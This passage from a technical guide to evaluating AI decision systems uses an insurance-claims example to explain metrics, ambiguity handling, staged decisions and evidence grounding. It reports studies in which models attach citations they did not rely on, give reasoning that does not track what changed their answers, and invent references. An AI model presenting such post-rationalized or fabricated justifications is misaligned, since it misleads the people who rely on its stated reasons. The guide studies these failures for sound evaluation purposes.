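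They chose the thresholds using the same data, so results on new data may be worse. Twenty-five decisions is also a very small sample. If 15% of a community's decisions were indefensible, a random 25 would still meet the 90% threshold about one time in four. Most of the exclusions came from the ambiguity limit, since raising the defensibility threshold from 85% to 90% excluded no further communities.

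### The case for following precedent

A test that accepts every defensible decision can miss unfair treatment. An insurer's system could pay one householder's claim, refuse an identical claim from another, and still pass because each decision is defensible on its own. The principle that like cases should be treated alike gives the insurer a reason to match its past decisions even where the policy allows a different one.

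Past decisions can also contain knowledge missing from the written rules. O'Herlihy and Català attribute some of the disagreement on Reddit to unwritten norms that moderators enforce. A community may value those norms, and a model that ignores them can make decisions that are defensible under the written rules and still moderate poorly.

Borkakoty and colleagues found this inconsistency when they combined their 40 return requests with ten customer personalities and gave the resulting 400 scenarios to four models. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. When the researchers ran each model three times on a smaller set, pairs of runs from the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed between runs. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly more favorable results,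 although personality has no bearing on whether a product is unused.

Past decisions can be mistaken or outdated, and if handlers disagreed, there is no settled practice to follow. The insurer can still test consistency without assuming that old decisions were right. It can run each ambiguous claim several times, changing only irrelevant details such as the claimant's tone, and measure how many pairs of runs agree. If two of three runs pay and one refuses, one of the three pairs agrees. The insurer should report this agreement rate next to the share of acceptable decisions. Where past handling was consistent and still fits the policy, the insurer can write that practice down as a rule.

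### Clarify the policy, accept several answers or report separately

The insurer first has to find its ambiguous cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by asking a group of people whether a policy permits a specific action. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. If the average answer is *x*, the disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group is evenly divided. If eight of ten handlers think the split payment is allowed, the score is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64.

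It is safer to assess a policy's ambiguity with real handlers than with a language model. When models were asked to rate ambiguity directly, their ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order on a set designed to expose this weakness. Simulating a group of raters worked better, but the results correlated at only 0.48 with human disagreement across 20 policies.

If the gap is unintentional, clarifying the policy is usually the best fix. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes either rewriting the rule or restricting how people and models may interpret it. For example, an insurer could specify that an exception always overrides a general rule. Borkakoty and colleagues tested clarification on 80 scenarios and found that it improved average scores on every dimension they measured. An instruction that dictated the outcome did worse, partly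 because it forced some models into decisions that contradicted their reasoning.

Clarifying the policy also settles future cases. The maintainers of τ³-bench revised all seven tasks that Cao identified but left the policy unchanged. In one task the customer now asks for an upgrade followed by a flight change, and in another the customer refuses any upgrade. The expected answers to the two tasks are compatible, although Cao objects that they are opposite answers under the same clause. Both follow from the rule Cao proposes, that an agent should not suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer asks for it. The policy doesn't state that rule, so the next person to write a test case will have to guess.

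If the flexibility is intentional, the test should accept several answers. Dong and colleagues point out that flexible rules can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Experts should fix the set of acceptable answers before the run so that they aren't tempted to excuse whatever the system did. Each answer should describe everything the system should do in the case. In the airline example, a certificate with a flight change fits one reading, and a certificate without a flight change fits another. A list of permitted actions would also accept a flight change with no certificate, which fits neither.

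Accepting several answers also avoids running the system again. In a baggage task that Xiao and Cai describe, the total cost is $1,019 or $949, depending on which bags get the free allowance. The tester can regrade the saved answers to accept both amounts. Adding an instruction to choose the cheapest allocation would change the input, so the system would have to be run again.

Accepting more than one answer to a case can inflate the score. Suppose a test has 100 cases that a system can only approve or refuse, and both answers are acceptable in 20 of them. The system can't fail those 20. If it gets 60 of the other 80 right, its success rate on those 80 is 75%, but its score across all 100 is 80%. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately and assess the ambiguous cases by how consistently the system decides them.

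Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the older τ-bench lists known problems in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, and Princeton offers a clean version with the other 26. The clean version excludes ambiguous tasks as well as those with wrong reference answers, which makes comparisons between systems fairer. But an insurer's system will still receive ambiguous claims after release, so the insurer also needs to know how the system handles them.

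## State accuracy: did the system classify the case correctly?

State accuracy compares the state the system assigned with the reference answer. The insurer measures it on the 304 claims where the file held enough evidence and the system made a decision, 190 covered and 114 not covered. The system abstained on the other 16 claims with enough evidence. The measure also excludes 36 claims that the system decided without enough evidence, because those decisions were premature whichever state it chose.

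A confusion matrix sorts the decisions by correct state and assigned state:

| Reference answer | System: covered | System: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 178 | 12 (wrong denials) | 190 |
| Not covered | 18 (wrong payments) | 96 | 114 |
| Total | 196 | 108 | 304 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, here (178 + 96)/304 = 90.1%. It depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 95% of the claims were covered, a program that paid every claim would score 95%. The insurer's system would score 93.2% if its error rates on covered and uncovered claims stayed the same.

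Per-class recall is the share of cases in a given state that the system classifies correctly. It is 178/190 = 93.7% for covered claims and 96/114 = 84.2% for claims that are not covered. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 88.9%. The program that pays everything has recalls of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the mix of claims.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) treats the reference answers and the system's answers as two lists of ones and zeros and calculates the correlation between them:

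MCC = (178 × 96 − 12 × 18) / √(190 × 114 × 196 × 108) = 0.788

A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for chance agreement. If the system had chosen its 196 "covered" claims at random, it would have matched the reference answer in (190/304)(196/304) + (114/304)(108/304) = 53.6% of cases on average. Kappa divides the system's improvement over that rate by the largest improvement possible: (0.901 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.787.

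Researchers disagree about which of these numbers is best. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, point out that MCC is high only if the system finds most cases of both kinds and most of its verdicts of both kinds are right. But they concede that MCC changes with the often arbitrary mix of cases in the test, and that no single number is as informative as the whole confusion matrix.

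The choice of metric can change which system ranks first. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) re-examined a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organizers ranked systems by average recall across the three classes, and two systems tied for first at 68.1%. One of them had a recall of 88% on one class and 51% on another. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy, and its recalls all lay between 64% and 70%. Opitz recommends reporting several metrics and, when there are few classes, the recall for each.

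### Every rate needs its denominator

The insurer's 12 wrong denials are 3.9% of all 304 decisions, 6.3% of the 190 covered claims and 11.1% of the 108 denials. A householder with a valid claim would care about the 6.3%, and a supervisor who checks denials would care about the 11.1%. If a report gives only "the wrong denial rate", readers can't tell which of the three it is.

Some of these rates also change when the mix of cases does. Suppose only 30% of the claims arriving after release are covered, and the system's recall for each kind of claim stays the same. Wrong payments would then rise from 9% of all payments (18/196) to 28%. The insurer can therefore use the recalls from the test to forecast errors under a new mix, but it can't assume that the share of payments that are wrong will stay the same.

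The way cases are grouped can turn an excellent score into a useless one. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested a safety classifier on a set of computer code with known security flaws. It was right on 96.86% of single functions but only 50.00% of functions in matched pairs, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. A classifier that always gives both functions in a pair the same answer scores exactly 50%.

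A case can also involve many smaller judgments. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on 3,780 auto, property and health insurance claims, with separate reference answers for each rule, the decision to pay and the amount. The best accuracy on single rules was 95.48%, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.90% of claims. The average claim involves about 23 rules, so if errors were independent, 95.48% accuracy on each rule would leave about 35% of claims without an error.

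The six models made the right decision to pay or refuse in 74% to 80% of claims. They got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four human experts who reviewed about a tenth of the claim families averaged 97% on the decision. A language model wrote the claims from a list of rules, so real files may be harder. Even so, the drop in accuracy when the amount is counted is a good reason to score the decision and the amount separately.

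### When one error costs more than another

Accuracy counts a wrong denial and a wrong payment as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the two kinds of error are rarely equal. In cancer screening, a missed tumor may kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. Yet accuracy was the most common measure in papers from two of the three 2024 conferences they surveyed.

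Suppose a wrong denial costs the insurer 5 units, counting appeals and the harm to the householder, and a wrong payment costs 1. The system's errors then cost 12 × 5 + 18 × 1 = 78. A rival system makes more errors but fewer of the expensive kind:

| | System | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong payments | 18 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 88.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.9% | 84.9% |
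| MCC | 0.788 | 0.751 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.787 | 0.734 |
| Total cost | 78 | 52 |

The rival does worse on all four standard measures but costs a third less. Balanced accuracy doesn't correct for this, because it gives extra weight to errors on the rarer class, which cost less here. One wrong denial lowers recall for covered claims by 1/190, while one wrong payment lowers recall for uncovered claims by 1/114, so a wrong payment counts about 1.7 times as much as a wrong denial.

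The 5-to-1 ratio is only an estimate. If a wrong denial costs *r* times as much as a wrong payment, the rival is cheaper when 4*r* + 32 < 12*r* + 18, which simplifies to *r* > 1.75, so the insurer only has to be confident that the true ratio is above 1.75. The answer also depends on the mix of claims. If only 30% were covered, the rival would be cheaper only above a ratio of about 6.8, so at 5 to 1 the insurer should keep the original system.

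The same calculation helps with published comparisons. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 model outputs, 83 of which contain violations. Grader A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Grader B misses 36 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (about 90% against 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), and Collot and colleagues call A the better grader. That choice suits their purpose of comparing how often different models commit violations. For someone who has to deal with each error, A is better only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

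If the system estimates the probability *p* that a claim is covered, the costs also determine when it should pay. Denying the claim costs 5*p* on average and paying it costs 1 − *p*, so paying is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1/6. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 30% of the claims rated at 30% are covered. When the costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the excess cost over a plausible range of cost ratios.

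A cruder approach is to count the more costly error twice. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that check supplier invoices, where the costly error is missing a faulty invoice. Overall accuracy makes up 30% of the score, and recall on faulty invoices another 30%. This avoids estimating costs, but a system that flags every invoice gets full marks for recall.

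### Errors between ordered classes

Some states have a natural order, such as routine, priority and emergency. Suppose two systems each sort 100 of the insurer's claims into these classes and get 80 right. The first system's 20 errors are all between neighboring classes, while the second system's errors are all emergencies treated as routine. The second system is much more dangerous, even though both are 80% accurate.

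One remedy is to count how many steps each answer is from the correct class. The first system is wrong by an average of 0.2 steps per claim and the second by 0.4. But counting steps treats an emergency handled as routine the same as a routine claim handled as an emergency. It also gives the gap between routine and priority the same weight as the gap between priority and emergency. The insurer can avoid both problems by giving each of the six possible errors its own penalty.

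### Scoring the end state of a database

When a system acts by changing records, a program can check the records themselves. τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service test, works this way, and Srivastava and colleagues reuse its scoring for their airline cases. The steps are:

1. Load a fresh copy of the database as it stood at the start of the case.
2. Replay the reference actions on it and save the end state.
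3. Load another fresh copy and let the system handle the case.
4. Compare the two end states.

The records must match exactly, and the system must have told the customer every required fact. If either condition fails, the case scores zero.

In the washing-machine claim, the reference actions would mark the claim as covered, file a provisional letter and create a $6,400 payment request that awaits a manager's approval. The comparison would reveal a wrong sum, a payment released without approval or an accidental change to another claim. It should ignore details that can legitimately differ, such as the time of an entry. It can't be used to assess the letter's wording, because two good letters will rarely be identical.

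End-state scoring lets the system reach the result by any route, which is useful when several routes are acceptable. But it doesn't show what happened on the way. Reading a file changes nothing in the database, so a matching end state doesn't show whether the system opened the plumber's report or looked at another customer's records. If the system pays the wrong person and then cancels the payment, the final balances may still be correct. The end state may also match when the system checked a customer's identity only after making the change that required the check.

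Comparing database states is especially weak for cases that call for no change, because a system that crashes immediately also leaves the database in the right state. The check on required facts catches the crash only if the case has such facts. A matching database also doesn't establish that the system followed the policy. In the airline cases, a model judge records policy compliance, but this doesn't affect the score.

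### Decisions made in stages

Many cases involve a series of decisions. A householder with a flooded kitchen may first need drying equipment, then emergency repairs, and finally a decision on the insurance claim. If a system refuses the drying equipment on the first day and correctly finds the claim covered on the tenth, the final state is right, but mold may have grown in the walls in the meantime.

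Chen and colleagues measured this problem in hospital medicine in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, published in November 2026. They used 300 cases from three sources: 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the American hospital database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark. They tested seven AI systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

The researchers split each case into checkpoints, one at admission and another whenever new results arrived. At each checkpoint, they gave the system only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, without the real doctors' opinions. The system then had to propose diagnoses, tests, treatment and whether to keep or discharge the patient. At the last checkpoint, it gave a final diagnosis.

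Graders rated each decision's clinical validity from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable) and its potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scales are separate because an unjustified test may be harmless and a defensible treatment may carry a real risk. Each decision received the rating of its worst element and counted as potentially unsafe if its potential harm was moderate or severe.

A model judge rated every decision. Clinically trained annotators then rated a sample of 300 complete runs, and three of them independently scored each of the 1,372 decisions. The researchers used the median score, but a senior physician settled any large disagreement. The sample included extra runs that the model judge had flagged, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all 1,289 runs.

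| Source | Acceptable final diagnosis, but at least one potentially unsafe decision earlier | Acceptable final diagnosis, but at least one clinically unacceptable decision earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5%) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9%) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0%) |

The percentages are shares of the runs with an acceptable final diagnosis, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. In the Chinese hospital cases, 78.6% of all runs ended with an acceptable diagnosis, so about 79 of every 100 runs would pass a test of the final diagnosis. Only about 35 would pass without a potentially unsafe decision along the way.

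The most common failure was omitting an urgent action, which made up 42% of the failures that physicians identified in the Chinese cases. Settling on a diagnosis too early made up 15%. The share of potentially unsafe decisions was 23% at admission and 29% at the second-to-last checkpoint.

These rates per decision are much lower than the 55.2% per run because a run is counted if it contains even one unsafe decision. Longer cases have more opportunities for one, which may explain part of the difference between the ASCENT cases, which averaged 2.7 checkpoints, and the MIMIC-IV cases, which averaged 5.8. But length isn't the only factor. In the Chinese cases, 40.5% of the runs with an acceptable final diagnosis had a potentially unsafe decision within the first two intermediate checkpoints.

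Scoring only the final diagnosis would also have ranked the systems differently. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its successful runs contained potentially unsafe decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

Using the final diagnosis as the reference answer at every stage doesn't solve the problem, because it can give worse decisions higher scores. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave five systems the complete record, including later test results, and asked what they would do at each earlier point. The systems named the documented final diagnosis in 90.9% of these decisions, compared with 87.4% when they received the evidence in order. But the model judge rated only 41.9% of the decisions as defensible on what was known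 at the time, compared with 69.7% when the evidence arrived in order.

For claims handled in stages, the insurer should save the state at every stage and write a reference answer for each, based on the file as it stood at that stage. A claim that the system decides once from a complete file needs only one reference answer.

### How far to trust ratings of potential harm

The harm ratings describe what could have happened if someone had followed a system's advice. No patient was treated on that advice, so the 55.2% isn't a rate of injury. The study also didn't rate the real doctors' decisions on the same scale, so it can't show whether the systems were more or less dangerous than ordinary care.

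Replaying old records may make a system's final diagnoses look better than they would be in practice. If the system failed to order an urgent test that the real doctors had ordered, the result still appeared at a later checkpoint, whereas in live use it might never arrive.

The annotators often disagreed about harm. Their agreement was 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and agreement was only 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. Taking a median and referring large disagreements to a senior physician gives a usable answer, but a different panel could draw the line between mild and moderate harm differently and get a different headline rate.

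The annotators also knew each patient's final diagnosis. They were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but the experiments on outcome bias suggest that such instructions don't fully work. Knowing that a patient had heart disease could make an earlier omission look more dangerous than it did when the decision was made.

A model judge can't replace the panel. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physician-based ratings. The physicians assigned a lower level of harm to 71% of the decisions that the judge rated severely harmful.

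## Evidence grounding: do the claims trace to what was retrieved?

The insurer's system put 274 claims in the right state, but that doesn't show it had evidence for its reasons. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested five versions of a system that answers questions about residential leases in New South Wales, all built on the same language model. Two versions had the same accuracy, 83.7%, on 300 test questions. The cited evidence fully supported 84.5% of the material claims in one version's answers and 91.2% in those of the other, which also checked its statements against their sources.

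### Turning a letter into a list of claims

To measure grounding, a grader works through four steps:

1. Split the output into claims, each of which can be true or false separately.
2. Find the passage that the system cited for each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Mistakes in splitting text into claims carry through to the score. Suppose a letter states that a burst hose flooded the kitchen and the hallway, but the plumber's report mentions only the kitchen. A grader that treats the sentence as one claim may pass it because the report supports the part about the kitchen. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly in an automatic checker.

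Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem, because a fragment such as "it lasted for weeks" means little without the rest of the sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests checking each fragment a second time alongside the full claim. The splitting instructions in *TriQua* (2026) keep the word "not" inside the claim, since "the policy does not cover worn parts" would otherwise become "the policy covers worn parts".

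A program can propose how to split the text into claims, but people should check the result. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends that annotators follow a written guideline to accept, split, merge or reject each proposed claim. It also recommends reporting in the evaluation how often they made changes.

For the third step, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives strict rules, written for medical answers. The judge can use only the quoted passage as evidence, not general medical knowledge. If the passage contradicts any point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if it supports the rest. A judge who can't decide between two verdicts chooses the one less favorable to the claim. The rules also separate claims that overstate the source from claims that add something the source doesn't mention. If the plumber wrote that the hose "probably" burst, a letter that drops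 the "probably" overstates the report.

### Support, recall and precision

The verdicts can produce three different scores:

Claim support rate = claims that the retrieved evidence supports / all claims

Citation recall = claims that their own citations, taken together, fully support / all claims

Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose the system writes a letter denying a claim for a damaged bathroom floor. The letter contains five claims and six citations:

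| Claim | Citation | Does the citation support the claim? | Does any retrieved document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The policy was in force. | Policy schedule | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The bathroom floor is damaged. | Photographs | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The shower had leaked for weeks. | Plumber's report, photographs | The report does, the photographs don't | Yes |
| 4. The repair would cost $3,100. | Photographs | No | Yes, the repair estimate |
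| 5. The policy excludes gradual leaks. | Clause 9 | No, clause 9 is about frost | No |

The claim support rate is 4/5, or 0.8. Citation recall is 3/5, because the fourth claim cites the wrong document. Citation precision is 3/6.

Precision and recall should be measured together because a system can raise its recall by citing more. A response that cited every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall and very low precision (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023).

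Papers define citation precision differently when several citations share a claim. For example, one document may fully support a claim while two others each support half of it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* counts partial support only if no single citation is sufficient, so precision is 1/3. *InsightRAG* (2026) also gives 1/3, because it counts a citation only if it is sufficient alone or the others would be insufficient without it. The human scoring rules in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) count every citation that at least partially supports a fully supported statement, so precision is 3/3. A report should therefore state the rule it used next to any precision score.

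### Why a letter that scores 0.8 can fail

The bathroom letter should fail despite its score of 0.8, because the whole denial rests on the exclusion, which is the unsupported claim. Suppose the policy does exclude gradual leaks, but in clause 12, which the system never opened. The denial would then count as correct for state accuracy, but the letter cites clause 9, which is about frost, so a householder who looks it up won't find the exclusion there.

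The insurer therefore needs a separate pass-or-fail test, which a decision passes only if the retrieved evidence supports every material claim. In the letter, the third and fifth claims are material, and the denial would stand even if the other three were wrong. Liang and colleagues similarly fail a whole answer for a single unsupported deadline, amount or obligation.

Of the insurer's 274 correct decisions, 240 pass this test (87.6%). For the other 34, the system's evidence doesn't establish why the decision is correct. The insurer can also run the test on the 30 wrong decisions to help find their causes. The system may have misapplied a rule if the evidence supports every material claim in a wrong decision, or missed a document if it doesn't.

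Whether a claim is material depends on the rest of the case. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of a benefit that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision for an applicant who has a job, but an applicant without one is ineligible either way. A grader can test whether a claim is material by supposing it is false and checking whether the decision still follows. If a denial letter gives two independent reasons, neither is strictly necessary, so the tester should require full support for at least one and record the other as an error if it lacks support.

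Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognize which evidence could change a decision. It was right on 68% of 207 test items, but answering "not critical" every time would have been right on 59%. For now, having an experienced handler mark the material claims is safer.

### Choosing a program to judge support

If each of the insurer's 400 outputs contains five claims, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports 2,000 claims, so the insurer may want to use an automatic scorer. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) tested eight scorers to find out whether one that works on one dataset also works on another. The main test used 1,610 sentences from four datasets, in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. Some of the scorers compare words or meanings, and others are entailment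 models, which are trained to recognize whether one text follows from another.

The audit measured each scorer by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen supported sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three of the scorers show the problem:

| Scorer | AttributedQA, short claims | LFQA, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 |
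| BERTScore, which compares meanings word by word | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MiniCheck, an entailment model built to check support | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on the first dataset and little better than guessing on the second. Long answers alone don't explain the drop, because the same model also scored highest, at 0.80, on another set of long answers. None of the eight scorers was close to the best on all four datasets.

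Choosing the scorer with the best average doesn't solve this either. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, its AUROC averaged 0.172 below that of the best scorer there. Using the general entailment model everywhere would have done better. MiniCheck was the safest fixed choice, averaging 0.044 below the best scorer. A model judge avoided the worst failures, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the sentences.

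The audit covers only English text, and it doesn't show that a poor scorer would change which of two systems looks better. Still, a drop from 0.90 to 0.53 is large enough that the insurer shouldn't rely on a scorer's published results. It can have handlers label a few hundred claims from its own letters and choose the scorer that agrees with them best.

### Is the source real, and does it apply?

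Support is only one of four things to check about a citation:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Was it current and authoritative for this case?
4. Did the system use it?

Language models still invent sources. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find and subtracted the share from before language models were in wide use. Extrapolating from data up to August, they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version after peer review. A study in *The Lancet*, summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers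 in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Web addresses have a similar problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses cited by ten AI systems, all since replaced by newer ones. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues consider these estimates conservative, but any real page the archive missed would also count as invented, raising the figure. When they gave three newer models a tool for checking addresses, the share that didn't work fell below 1%.

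An insurer's system should cite only documents from a closed archive, so a program can check almost completely reliably whether each cited document and passage appears in the record of what the system retrieved. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical audits, uses a rule to check whether each policy citation leads to a real passage, and a model judge to decide whether the passage supports the claim. It also scores citations to policy separately from citations to patient records. The insurer could likewise score citations to policy clauses and claim files separately, since it would fix errors in the two differently.

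A real source that supports the claim may still be the wrong one. The system could quote an exclusion word for word from the 2023 edition of a policy when the householder bought the 2025 edition. It could also rely on a handler's informal note about a clause, even though the note has no authority. In the lease study, adding a check of jurisdiction, tenancy type and topic raised the share of supported claims from 70.2% to 77.8%, while accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 83.0%. A program can compare a policy's edition with the date of the damage, but someone first has to record which documents are authoritative.

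### Citations that the system did not use

A citation can pass the first three checks even if the source had no effect on the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the source was retrieved and affected the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training and then attach a retrieved document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader can't detect it because the output looks the same as when the citation is faithful.

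They devised a planted-passage test to reveal it:

1. The model answers a question and cites passage A for a statement.
2. The tester copies a few words of that statement to the end of passage B, which otherwise has no connection to it. Passage A stays available.
3. The model answers again. If it now cites passage B, it has probably matched words instead of using the content.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a model trained to cite documents. It cited the planted passage in 12% of cases when passage B came from a random document, 57% when B was a relevant document that the model hadn't cited, and 55% when the model had already cited B for something else.

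These raw rates have no control in which nothing is planted. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test with that control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four sets of questions. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

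The control makes a different amount of difference in each version of the test:

- If the model retrieved passage B but didn't cite it for the statement, the control rate is zero. Without the planted words, the input is the same as before and so is the answer.
- If the answer already cites passage B for another statement, the control rate is 100%. Counting any citation of B then gives raw rates of 79% to 90%, which look alarming but are lower than without planting. Counting only citations attached to the original statement gives a real effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.
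- If passage B comes from an unrelated question, the researchers had to measure the control. Models cited such passages in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

In the first version, which Khan and Bhuyan treat as their main measure, the model followed the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

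These percentages show how often a few copied words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer only from the passages could legitimately cite passage B, since after planting it contains the words of the claim. They didn't read the flagged cases to find out how often this applies.

Research on a model's internal workings makes it more plausible that models cite by matching words. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, and less on the part of the model's state that represented the answer. The model was small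 and the main experiments used questions about single facts, so a larger model that handles long claim files may work differently.

### Removing or changing the decisive document

A more direct way to test whether a document matters is to change it and run the case again. The previous sections removed documents to make files insufficient for a decision. Changing a document the system cites tests whether its decision responds to that evidence.

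In the washing-machine claim, the tester could change the plumber's report to say that the hose had dripped for months instead of bursting. The policy covers only sudden escapes of water, so the decision should change from "covered" to "not covered". If it doesn't, the system probably isn't using the report. Its decision may instead be based on the usual cause of washing-machine floods, a burst hose.

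Zhang and colleagues edit a piece of evidence in six ways: they remove it, reverse it, replace it with an alternative, replace it with something irrelevant, weaken it or strengthen it. They also paraphrase the evidence and add distracting text, neither of which should affect the decision. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) tests diagnosis in a similar way, by removing one symptom at a time. The diagnosis should change only when the removed symptom distinguishes the disease.

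Like the test with insufficient files, a test that removes cited evidence needs a control. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) removes the cited evidence in one run and the same amount of uncited evidence in another. Suppose that removing the cited document changes 35 of 50 decisions, and removing an uncited one changes 5. Then about 30 of the 50 decisions changed because the missing document was the cited one. The tester should also run some unedited cases twice, since a system's answers can vary by chance.

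Systems often fail these tests. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that fact-checking models often kept their verdict after researchers removed the evidence for it, and that their internal state moved closer to the one they had when answering from training alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's input, for a total of 1,303 removals. Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly (0.215) with changes in the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning was a poor guide to which articles affected the forecast.

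A model can cite the right documents even when its output also depends on documents it didn't cite. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that a human would choose. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

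If a tester changes or deletes a fact in a document and the decision stays the same, the system isn't always at fault, because another document may contain the same fact. The tester has to edit every document that contains it, or the file will be inconsistent. Changing a fact is usually more informative than deleting it, because the file stays the same length and the correct decision is still clear. If the decision changes, the document affected it, but the reason given in the letter may still differ from what produced the decision.

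### Right answers from the model's own knowledge

One objection is that if a model learned enough in training to decide a claim correctly, marking it down for a missing citation seems pedantic, since the householder gets the same money either way. Strict grounding may even make answers worse.

In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten documents for each of a set of scientific questions. The organizers had marked as relevant 90% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited and 100% of those Claude Opus 4.7 cited. But a model judge found that the cited documents supported only 42% and 53% of the claims in the models' answers, respectively. These answers still resembled the reference answers more closely than a smaller model's did, even though the smaller model's claims were much better grounded.

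Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two models answered mostly from their training. Their evidence for this is limited, because their score measures whether the cited documents support the claims, not where the claims came from. The evidence also comes from just 47 questions and a single uncalibrated judge. But the results show that choosing the right documents doesn't guarantee that the claims are in them.

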